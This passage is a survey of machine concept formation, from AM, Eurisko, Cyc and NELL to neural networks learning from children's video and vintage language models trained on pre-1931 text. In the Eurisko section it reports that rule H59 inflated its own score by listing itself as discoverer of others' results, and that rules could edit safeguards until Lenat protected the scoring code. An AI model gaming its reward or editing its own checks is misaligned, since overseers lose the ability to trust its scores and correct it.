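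Lenat and Brown went further in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, arguing that representation has a unique role in forming theories. If they are right, some of the credit for AM's discovery of the primes belongs to whoever chose the representation. Lenat made a similar point about AM's starting concepts, which included the *bag*, a collection that can contain the same thing more than once. Bags are the natural way to write down what goes into a sum or a product (12 is the product of the bag 2, 2, 3), so he thought AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance.

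Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider problem in AI, that researchers build impressive programs without making the programs' theoretical content clear. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat's thesis supports this criticism on at least one point. He wanted to record how much each rule contributed but could not easily do so, because many of the rules were intertwined in large pieces of code. In a simpler experiment, he gave every concept the same starting score, and AM did noticeably worse but kept working. In another, he removed *equality*, and AM never found numbers.

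### Eurisko and rules that change

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 to supply what AM lacked. It treated its own rules as concepts, so that rules could create and edit other rules. For years the results were terrible. Each rule had an "if" part and a "then" part, some of them more than a page long, and almost any change to code that long broke it. Lenat solved this by dividing the rules into many small labelled parts, or slots, each with a narrow purpose. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the edits began to produce good rules. Eurisko could also define new kinds of slot, and did so about once for every seven rules it found.

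Eurisko's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, in which players design a fleet under about 200 pages of rules and then fight with it. A ship had 50 parameters and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so there were far too many combinations to search one by one. Lenat gave Eurisko the game's concepts, a reasonable first fleet and ways of altering it. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into design rules.

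Most players entered the 1981 tournament with about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missile weapons. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit, an idea that came from a simulation in which a lifeboat was the only survivor. After four exchanges of fire in a typical battle, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had one. Eurisko won that year and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

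Lenat points out that these designs exploited loopholes and had little bearing on real navies. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The simulator could verify designs exactly and with little computation, but only for success in the game.

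The work took 1,300 hours of computer time. Every morning Lenat reviewed the night's results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The split is his estimate, since he reports no run without the morning reviews.

Eurisko's results in elementary mathematics were mixed. In 500 hours, it evaluated a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new rules. One was to look for a fast way to calculate an inverse function before using it. But none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory, which is what AM had needed.

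The freedom to change rules also created a new way to fail. One of the first rules that Eurisko made, H59, soon had nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat could not see why. The reason was that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. Other rules used similar tricks, and because they could edit Eurisko's code, they could have edited any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where no rule could change it. Another rule was to delete all machine-made rules, on the grounds that they were terrible. Early on, Eurisko happened to apply this rule to the rule itself and deleted it, which ended the problem.

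Protecting the scoring code stops a rule from faking its score, but it doesn't improve the scoring. In mathematics, Eurisko's scoring relied only on its built-in standards of interest and Lenat's opinion. Haase (1987) observes in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed AM, and concludes from Eurisko that the form of a program's concepts has to fit closely with their meaning.

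Lenat soon moved on to a third explanation, that both programs had started with much too small a core. In a paper quoted by Dietterich (1987) in *Lenat's AM program*, he and Edward Feigenbaum concluded that the programs had been limited by "the need to have a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", meaning the everyday knowledge that people assume everyone shares.

### Cyc and the wait for reading

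Lenat had already begun to build a larger core. He started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later continued it at his own company, Cycorp, until his death in 2023. He planned for people to first write down common sense in formal logic, including facts that encyclopedias omit, such as that a person can't be in two cities at once. Once Cyc had enough knowledge to understand ordinary text, it would learn mainly by reading. After it caught up with human knowledge, it would do its own research. In the 1980s, Lenat expected reading to overtake hand entry in the mid-1990s.

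In 1995, Douglas Lenat reported that Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, after roughly 100 person-years of work. In 2006, Cycorp researchers reported that it had 2.2 million assertions about 250,000 terms. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million.

Cyc had a million axioms after 100 person-years of work, or 10,000 per person-year, and 30 million after 2,000 person-years, or 15,000 per person-year. The comparison is rough, because the later total counts many simple facts along with general rules. Even so, the rate rose by only half, and it should have risen many times over if Cyc had begun to learn mainly by reading.

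Cyc did make some use of text. In 2005, Cycorp researchers wrote that after twenty years it had enough common sense to start helping to expand its own knowledge. This was about a decade later than Lenat had expected. They described early work on using web searches to find facts, which they presented as help with entering knowledge, with full automation as a long-term goal.

In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc's explicit knowledge and step-by-step reasoning made its answers easier to trust and check than those of language models, and that the two approaches should be combined. Cycorp also found paying customers. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has called Cyc a catastrophic failure, partly because it always needed more knowledge and could not grow by itself. Liu agrees that it failed and points to Lenat's repeated predictions of a breakthrough. Both sides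 could be right, since a hand-built system can be useful to a hospital or a bank without ever learning to read. But the plan was to supply a core and let it grow, and the project spent nearly all its time supplying the core.

### NELL and the internet cookies

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) started with a much smaller core and began reading immediately. Tom Mitchell and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University launched it in January 2010 with a little over 100 categories, such as *city* and *athlete*, and about 50 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for. They gave it 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL searched hundreds of millions of web pages for phrases that occurred with the examples. If "mayor of" often came before known cities, other names that followed it were probably cities too. NELL added the candidates with the strongest evidence to its knowledge base and used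 them to find more phrases.

This method can turn one mistake into many. NELL classified "internet cookies" as baked goods, then used sentences about deleting cookies to classify other things people delete, such as computer files, as baked goods too. To limit such errors, NELL compared the results of several learning methods and used rules about which categories can't overlap, such as cities and athletes.

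These checks slowed the drift but did not stop it. After 67 days, NELL had about 242,000 beliefs, and the team estimated from samples that 74% were correct. Accuracy fell from about 90% for beliefs added in the first third of the run to 71% in the second third and 57% in the last. NELL ran without help for its first six months. The researchers then began spending about five minutes on each category every two weeks to mark obvious errors. By October 2010 they estimated its accuracy at 87%, but they had also changed the system in other ways, so the corrections may not explain all of the improvement.

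NELL's collection of beliefs grew to more than 80 million by 2015 and about 120 million by 2018, but it assigned low confidence to many of them. At one point the project's website listed more than 50 million candidate beliefs, of which about 2.8 million had high confidence. Nearly all this growth came from new facts, such as another city or athlete, rather than new concepts.

NELL's team also tried to extend the concepts. In 2011, Thahir Mohamed, Estevam Hruschka and Mitchell described what they called a semi-automatic method for finding new relations between NELL's categories. Their program took two categories, such as musicians and instruments, and collected the phrases that linked known members of each. It grouped similar phrases, so "plays" and "is a master of" might end up together, and proposed each group as a relation. From 122 categories it produced 781 proposals, about half of which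 made sense. A classifier helped to sort the good proposals from the bad, but people had trained it on their own judgements. The new relations also connected only categories that NELL already had.

### What these histories can show

AM and NELL both got worse at extending their knowledge as they moved away from what people had given them, and Eurisko shows that a system can come to reward rules that discover nothing. These problems are worth looking for in any self-extending system, but their causes are much harder to identify. Dietterich complained that Lenat had given three explanations of AM in about a decade (its rules, its representation and its lack of common sense) and that nobody had tested any rigorously.

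Dietterich proposed a fourth explanation. He suspected that AM's ways of creating concepts happened to lead to a region full of interesting mathematics, so even a search without heuristics would have found a good deal. As evidence he cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, that applied a set of operations blindly and still found addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms. It did this without editing the code of any starting concept, which counts against the explanation based on Lisp. But Dietterich's list of what the program found doesn't include primes, and Shen chose the operations knowing what AM had found.

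If Dietterich was right, better rules would not have kept AM going for long, because it would still have run out of easy concepts. If Lenat's first explanation was right, a program that improves its own guidance might have gone further. DreamCoder does this in a limited way, by retraining its network as its library grows. Cyc's failure to read is even harder to explain. Cyc may have known too little, logic may be a poor form for common sense, or its language software may have been weak. None of the four projects had a neural network that could learn its own representations from raw data, so we can't tell from their histories whether a system with one would stall in the same places.

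## Neural networks that form basic concepts from raw data

People gave AM its starting concepts and DreamCoder its primitives, but a neural network can start without either. It adjusts its weights as it processes video, sound or text, and some of its internal units may come to represent objects or numbers even though nobody defined them. If this works, a machine could learn its core set of concepts as well as extend it.

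*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) separates two meanings researchers give to "innate". A learner can start with machinery for learning, such as an architecture and a training goal, or with content, such as the concept *object*. Every network starts with machinery that people chose, so experiments can only test whether it also needs built-in content. If a network learned *object* from video alone, that would show it doesn't. A failure would show much less, because a different network might succeed with the same video.

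### Learning by prediction

Most of these networks learn by filling in something missing. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe the method in general terms. A procedure G splits each piece of data x into an input and a target:

(x_in, x_tar) = G(x).

Training then adjusts the weights θ of the network f to minimize the average error L(f(x_in; θ), x_tar). For a video, the input might be the first second and the target the next second. Nobody has to label the data, because the target is already part of the video.

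Suppose a ball rolls behind a box and comes out on the other side. A network that predicts no change will be wrong when the ball reappears. To do better, it needs units that track the ball's position and speed while the ball is hidden. If the same units also work for a cat behind a sofa, they have begun to act as a concept of a lasting object. Training rewards such units but doesn't guarantee them, because a network can also reduce its error by learning that floors are usually brown.

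The choice of target matters too. A network that predicts every pixel has to deal with details such as the flicker of leaves, which are hard to predict and rarely important. V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, predicts a summary of the missing part. An encoder turns the video into lists of numbers, and a predictor fills in the numbers for whatever is hidden. Because the two learn together, the encoder tends to keep what is predictable and drop the rest. (It could make prediction trivially easy by encoding every frame the same way, so the training method has to prevent that.)

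### Words from a child's camera

The best-known experiment with a child's own experience is in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered about 1% of the child's waking hours.

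Their model has one network for images and another for words. Each turns its input into a vector, v for a frame and u for an utterance. Training makes the vectors similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and dissimilar otherwise. For a batch of N pairs, the error for matching frames to utterances is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ)],

where τ is a constant. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right utterance among all N, and a similar term matches utterances to frames. "Ball" occurs with many different scenes, but balls are what most of them have in common, so the vector for "ball" moves towards pictures of balls.

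In the test, the model received a word and four pictures and had to pick the picture that matched, so guessing would score 25%. It scored 61.6% on frames from the same child's recordings, covering 22 concepts. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the training pairs so that the words no longer matched what the child was looking at, the score fell to 26.7%. This shows that neither the pictures nor the words alone were enough for the model to do well.

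The model did much worse with photographs of single objects on a white background. It scored 34.7% across 64 categories, compared with 99.4% for CLIP, and exceeded 50% in only 16 of them. So the model had learned to sort things in one child's surroundings, but many of its categories barely extended to things outside those surroundings.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment with three children, using software to transcribe the speech. With 41 categories, the best models for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show. Using about three and a half times as much data from the same child raised the score on the original 22 concepts only from 56.9% to 63.2%.

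A much larger study suggests that the main obstacle is vision. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, trained models on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They used the same method for linking words to pictures throughout and changed only the image encoder. With an encoder that had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images, the model scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 common objects. With encoders that had learned only from the children's videos, it did far worse at every amount of data. All the encoders could sort the test photographs almost perfectly, but they differed when the model had to learn from scenes of cluttered rooms, where the named object might be small or half hidden.

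Most of what the children heard was also useless for this kind of learning. An AI model classified only about 10% of utterances as referring to something visible in the frame, although a human check suggested closer to 16%. Training on only the utterances classified this way raised the score from 81.6% to 88.8%, while training on the rest reduced it dramatically. Similarly, in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), models trained on head-camera video scored near chance on another set of tests, while models with the same architectures did almost as well as CLIP when trained on pictures with closely matching text.

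A toddler can follow a speaker's gaze to find out which object a word refers to. But in Frank and colleagues' experiment, a commercial AI model picked out the useful utterances, and curated internet pictures supplied the visual knowledge. Though the word learning was simple, it relied on a core that did not come from the child's experience. The models also began to learn from small amounts of data and improved more gradually than children, who learn very few words in their first year and then speed up sharply in their second.

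### Objects from the same recordings

Aw and colleagues show that a network can learn much more from children's videos when it is trained on a different task. Their network receives two frames less than half a second apart. It sees all of the first frame but only 10% of the second, in small scattered patches, and has to predict the rest. The patches are too few to show what things look like, so the network must learn what things look like from the first frame and use the patches to work out how those things have moved.

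A short program then uses these predictions to find objects. To find a cup, it shifts one small patch of the cup and has the network predict the new frame. If the rest of the cup moves in the prediction while the table stays still, the program marks the moving pixels as one object. This method required no labelled examples, and its results came close to those of several systems trained on large collections of hand-labelled images. The network was trained on 868 hours of video. A version trained on only 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it was trained on the clips just once and in order of the child's age.

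The network also scored close to 100% in almost every category of a physics test in which a hand moves one or two objects, while V-JEPA 2 did not when trained on the same children's videos. The test is fairly lenient, since a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true outcome than the starting frame is. It doesn't cover object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, because that would require a memory longer than two frames.

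Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism": the architecture, the learning rule and the short programs are built in, and the network learns everything else from experience. The network learned which pixels move together, but people wrote the program for finding objects, which already assumes that an object is whatever moves together. That assumption is a large part of the concept. The results also depended on the training task, and were much worse when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames.

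### Surprise at impossible events

Researchers test video models for object permanence much as psychologists test infants. They show a model two videos that differ in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen is still there when the screen is removed. They measure the model's "surprise" as its prediction error. The model passes if the error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

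Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA scored 98%, 66% and 62% on three sets of tests, IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel, respectively. Untrained networks and a model that predicts pixels scored near chance. A smaller version of V-JEPA averaged 85.7% on object permanence in IntPhys, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. But V-JEPA showed no significant gain on solidity, the principle that one solid thing can't pass through another, in either of the two sets that tested it. Training on just 128 hours of video was enough to score above chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues concluded that core knowledge doesn't have to be built in.

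A few months later, a harder test made that conclusion look weaker. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used more complex scenes, and most models scored at chance while people were almost perfect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) then compared models with very different training. A V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of children's head-camera video scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, while people scored 96.44%. Neither a child's viewpoint nor thousands of times more video made much difference. Su and colleagues suggest that a learner may also need information about its own movements and actions, though they didn't test this.

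It is also unclear what the prediction error measures. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling, so each movement was possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Which had the larger average error |
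|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | Stopping |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible | Stopping |

V-JEPA 2 had a larger error when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. An experiment with only the opening would have suggested that the model understood support, and one with only the platform would have suggested that it expected the ball to pass through solid objects. The error seems to have depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether the movement was possible.

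Other results from Hristov and colleagues support the same conclusion. In a separate set of videos, repeating a single frame usually produced a larger error than the original clip did, even though a still picture should be easier to predict. They also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the model's internal activity. On the IntPhys 2 videos, one probe distinguished possible events from impossible ones with 58% accuracy, while another identified which of four colour treatments a video had with 98% accuracy. The model therefore contains a little information about physical possibility, but its prediction error is a poor way to extract it.

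Probes do better with simpler scenes. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applied them to a pixel-predicting model, using the original IntPhys videos. The results suggest that information about permanence, continuity and solidity lies along two or three main directions in the model's internal activity. This compact code could reflect a general concept of how objects behave, or only a regularity in the 360 computer-generated videos.

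Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared the error in the part of the picture where the impossible thing happened with the usual average over the whole scene. They first tested a V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on children's videos. The two measures disagreed about which video was impossible in 43 of 150 pairs, but each was right in less than half of the pairs, so the model had little understanding to locate. The comparison was more informative for the model from Su and colleagues, which scored about 80% on tests of continuous movement using the scene average but only 54% using the local error, so much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. For a larger model trained on internet video, however, the local score was slightly higher than the overall one.

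Psychologists face the same problem with infants, who may look longer at an event for reasons that have nothing to do with physics, but researchers can run thousands of variations on a network and examine its inner workings. So far, Garrido and colleagues' claim has held up under this closer inspection for object permanence in simple scenes, but not as a general account of how a machine could come to understand solid objects. An engineer could train a model directly on permanence and solidity, and *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) supplies a large collection of three-dimensional scenes for this purpose. That may well produce better models, but the people who built the scenes would have chosen the concepts.

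### Number sense without counting lessons

Several groups have tested whether neural networks develop the approximate sense of number that infants have. As with infants, these tests must separate number from the area the items cover. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) describes networks that learned only to model images, with no task involving number. Their internal activity still reflected how many items there were. When the networks later compared two sets, number influenced their answers more than area or other visual features did, though those features also had some influence, as they do in people. Further training made the networks more precise, much as infants become more precise with age.

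A bolder claim was that individual number detectors appear in a network that learns only to recognise objects. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) argues that this was a statistical mistake, because the researchers tested a huge number of units on too few images. If a useless unit passes a test by luck one time in a hundred, a network with 40,000 useless units will appear to have about 400 number detectors. Zhang and Wu say the same method could find them in a network with random weights. They then trained a network directly on number and found that it still had trouble with the abstract concept, though it did better on unfamiliar kinds of images when the numbers were small.

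Learning from actions may work better. *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* (2020) describes a network that compares pictures of a scene before and after someone adds an object, removes one or only moves objects around. The network was trained only to identify which of these happened. It arranged pictures in order of number, and this order extended to larger sets even though the training scenes had no more than three objects. This is closer to the concept of number than a sense of "more dots", because the order depends on the relation between a set and the set with one more. However, the experimenters chose the actions, and adding one and removing one are already the relations *successor* and *predecessor*.

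None of these networks has a concept of seven. At most, they have something like the two number systems that infants start with.

### Concepts from text

Language models seem to have gone much further, since they can discuss prime numbers and object permanence fluently, but critics doubt that a system can learn concepts from text alone. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary. The learner could go from definition to definition forever without finding out what any word meant.

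In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a similar story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually it can pass for one of the islanders in small talk. Then the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out useful advice.

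More messages would not remove the basic difficulty. If everyone had always used "left" for right and "right" for left, their writing would have the same structure with two labels swapped. A learner that starts with no links to the world could therefore never learn from text which side "left" refers to. Fodor made the same complaint about causal diagrams.

The most direct evidence comes from research on models' internal activity. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could still use a probe to determine from the model's internal activity which squares held which pieces. When they edited that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had learned an internal representation of the board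 and used it to predict moves.

Researchers at Anthropic have found reusable units in much larger models. In 2024 they identified a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge came up in English, in other languages or in a picture. In 2025 they traced how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated a representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the representation works as a concept, because the model drew the correct conclusion from its replacement.

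This doesn't fully answer Harnad. The researchers could recognise the Othello board because they had seen one, and a game with the same rules but different pieces would have produced the same internal structure. That matters less for Othello or addition, where the rules are nearly all there is to know, than for colours and smells, which are harder to reduce to a structure. Defenders of language models can also point out that the text came from people who had seen dogs, so the word "dog" in a model has an indirect causal link to dogs. Many people know about quarks only through this kind of link, although they can relate what they read to things they have seen and touched. Harnad's objection also applies less directly to the many current models that learn from pictures as well as text.

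### Right definitions, wrong uses

The models' concepts may also be inconsistent. Teachers can infer that a student understands a concept from correct answers to a few well-chosen questions, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference fails for language models, which can answer such questions correctly without understanding the concept. In one example, a model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised the mistake when asked about the word. Across literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, the models nearly always defined a concept correctly but often failed to apply it.

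Children who can recite the number list but can't hand over three pennies show a similar gap, so it isn't unique to machines. Some of the failures may also come more from difficulty carrying out the task than from a poor grasp of the concept. Language models process text in fragments that don't show how words sound, which makes rhyming hard for them even if they have the concept of a rhyme. This doesn't explain the failures in game theory, where the model is given all the relevant information.

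Models that handle both text and images have had trouble with much simpler concepts. Garrido and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-7B pairs of videos and asked which one in each pair was physically impossible. Both models did barely better than untrained networks. Also in 2025, Yijiang Li and colleagues tested 230 models on 12 kinds of core knowledge, including object permanence. Larger models were better at advanced tasks, but size helped much less with abilities that people develop in infancy. This pattern reverses the order in which children learn and suggests that a model can gain the later concepts without building them on the earlier ones.

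All these models are at least one generation older than those of late 2026, which are far better at mathematics and programming. The results show which faults to test for, but not how often current models have them. A high score on difficult problems doesn't show that a model lacks these faults, since the models in both studies already did better on hard questions than their mistakes on easy ones would suggest.

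### What controlled training adds

If a model trained on the web passes a test of object permanence, it may have learned the concept from watching things move, from reading about infant psychology, or from examples very similar to the test. Nobody can check billions of documents to find out, and retraining a frontier model without some of them would be extremely expensive. When a model is trained on 61 hours of video, researchers know exactly what it received and can change it. Shuffling the words showed that Vong and colleagues' model relied on what the child was looking at when someone spoke. Frank and colleagues swapped the encoder to separate the problem of seeing from the problem of naming.

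But models trained on a small dataset can still depend on built-in assumptions. The matching method in the word-learning experiments relies on people's tendency to talk about what is in view. The models also receive speech as separate written words, whereas an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. During training, Vong and Lake's software cropped frames at random and sometimes flipped them, which teaches a network to recognize a ball even when part of it is missing or it faces the other way. In the recordings, the child decided where to look and the parents decided what to name, which are choices a machine would otherwise have to make.

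For the same reasons, a network's failure to learn a concept from video of children's lives doesn't prove that the concept must be innate. The camera recorded a small fraction of each child's life and nothing of what the child felt, reached for or wanted. The results so far suggest that networks can learn much of a core set of concepts, including which parts of a scene form an object and roughly how many things there are, if people choose a suitable task and a way to read out the answer.

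In these experiments, researchers look for concepts in the network after training ends. The network doesn't use what they find to learn anything further, so it doesn't extend its core set of concepts. Aw and colleagues propose feeding the network the objects and movements that their programs extract, as new things for it to predict. Better predictions might then reveal more complex concepts, which could also be fed back. The team leaves this cycle for future work.

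## Language models trained only on old texts

A network that learns *object* from a child's videos has learned a concept that people already had. Testing whether a machine could form a concept that nobody had given it is harder, because current language models have read about nearly every concept people have written down. One way to test this is to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it can reach the concept that people reached next. The model gets a huge core set of concepts from human writing, so the experiment tests only whether it can extend that set.

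### The Einstein test

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that researchers test a model on a recent discovery that it should not know about yet. He recognized that this would be difficult because most models learn from almost everything available. At a conference in New Delhi in early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version that uses an older discovery. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he would give a machine all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In this theory, matter curves space and time, and the curvature determines how matter moves. Hassabis expects a system to pass the test within the next decade.

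A stricter form of the Einstein test would require the builders to hand over their system before they know which discovery it will be tested on. Experts then choose a discovery, collect what people knew before it, and tell the system which problem to solve, without pointing to clues that only hindsight shows to be important. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, the experts supply the result. The system passes only if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

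The cutoff date determines which part of a discovery the model has to make. *LLMs can't jump* (Tom Zahavy, 2026) traces general relativity back to 1907, when Einstein realised that someone falling freely from a roof feels no gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, which treats the effects of gravity and of acceleration as locally the same. He published the idea soon afterwards, so a model trained on everything written up to 1911 would have it in its training data. The model would still have to find the mathematics of curved spacetime, which took Einstein years. A test of whether a machine could think of the equivalence principle itself should use only texts from before 1907.

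### Machina Mirabilis and the problem of scoring

Michael Hla chose an earlier cutoff date for his project, Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900, then gave it the observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity.

This task is easier than the one physicists faced, because whoever writes the prompt has already picked out the observations that turned out to matter. Rule and Piantadosi's method of counting outside help in bits gives a rough estimate of the difference. If physicists in 1900 knew of 1,000 puzzling results and the prompt lists the three that matter, the prompt supplies about 27 bits of outside help, because there are 166,167,000 ways to choose three results from 1,000.

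Scoring is also difficult, because a grader who knows modern physics can read too much into a vague answer. An answer that light consists of particles may sound like quantum theory, but Newton thought so too. Similarly, an answer that resembles relativity may come from an older theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether theory by proposing that objects shorten as they move through the ether. He did so in the 1890s, so a model that gives this explanation could be repeating him.

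A fair grader would therefore require more than the right words. For quantum theory, the model might have to state that the energy of each unit of light is proportional to its frequency, then use that relationship to predict something the prompt didn't mention. This would also test inference and reuse.

### Talkie-1930 and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model of the same kind, talkie-1930, in *Introducing talkie*. They call it a "vintage" language model. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

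They also trained a modern twin on text from the web, using the same architecture and amount of computing. Comparing the two helps show whether Talkie did badly on a test because of its old texts or because of its size. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on average across standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

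Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from a different mix of subjects and from bad transcription. All the old texts come from paper, and software often misreads old print. In controlled experiments, a model trained on transcriptions by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

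Researchers tested Talkie on something new to it by having it program in Python, a language created about sixty years after its cutoff. They gave several pairs of vintage and modern models a standard set of problems, along with a few finished programs as examples. A model counted as solving a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was right. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though larger vintage models did slightly better. Their correct programs were all either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

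Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. The model may understand them, but people wrote about inverse functions and ciphers long before 1930, so the concept was probably in Talkie's texts. Python's notation was new to the model, which learned a little of it from the examples. With 100 attempts, the model could also easily have succeeded by luck. A model that makes the right edit once in 50 attempts on average has an 87% chance of making it at least once in 100, and a test that people wrote then picks out the attempt that worked.

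### Leaks and gaps

Telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 would be much cheaper than training a new one only on old texts. But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. For example, a model told to answer as if it were 1910 might advise against a long visit to Belgium in 1914 without mentioning a war.

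Modern information also leaks into models trained from scratch. Old books often have modern introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents are misdated. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms, but Talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. It also had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The newest transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts into old texts, so more accurate transcription would not solve the problem.

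Modern knowledge can also get in through later training. A newly trained language model can only continue a text, so developers train it further to answer questions. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then used one current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade Talkie's answers, and conversations with another, Claude Opus 4.6, as further training material. They acknowledge that this gave Talkie some modern habits, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Writing in lists wouldn't distort the results of a physics test, but a grader trained on modern physics might reward answers that lean towards it.

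Researchers can check whether later text leaked into the training data by measuring how much probability a model assigns to descriptions of dated events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For several historical models, the probability began to fall around the cutoff date and was lower after it. A correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove that the model learned it from old texts, since it might have come from a modern account that slipped through.

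*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar test of a classical Chinese model whose training texts are supposed to end in 1840. The model's surprise rose gradually, starting before 1840. One reason is that most of its Qing dynasty material comes from court chronicles, which stop in 1820 because officials didn't compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856. Surprise also rose for other models trained on collections of older text that did not end in 1840, so the rise doesn't confirm the cutoff.

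A vintage model may know things from after its cutoff, so an apparent discovery may not be its own. It may also lack things from before the cutoff, which could explain a failure. A model trained mainly on English texts, for instance, might never have seen Einstein's early papers, which he wrote in German.

### Disguised discoveries and invented physics

Another approach uses a current model and hides the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues remove the technical terms from landmark discoveries, turn them into conceptual puzzles and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. Researchers can therefore test much stronger models than Talkie. But a model that has read the solution may recognise the puzzle by its structure, just as anyone who knows the story of Archimedes would recognise a question about measuring the volume of an oddly shaped crown. A failure would be more informative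 than a success, because it would show that the model couldn't use an answer it had already read.

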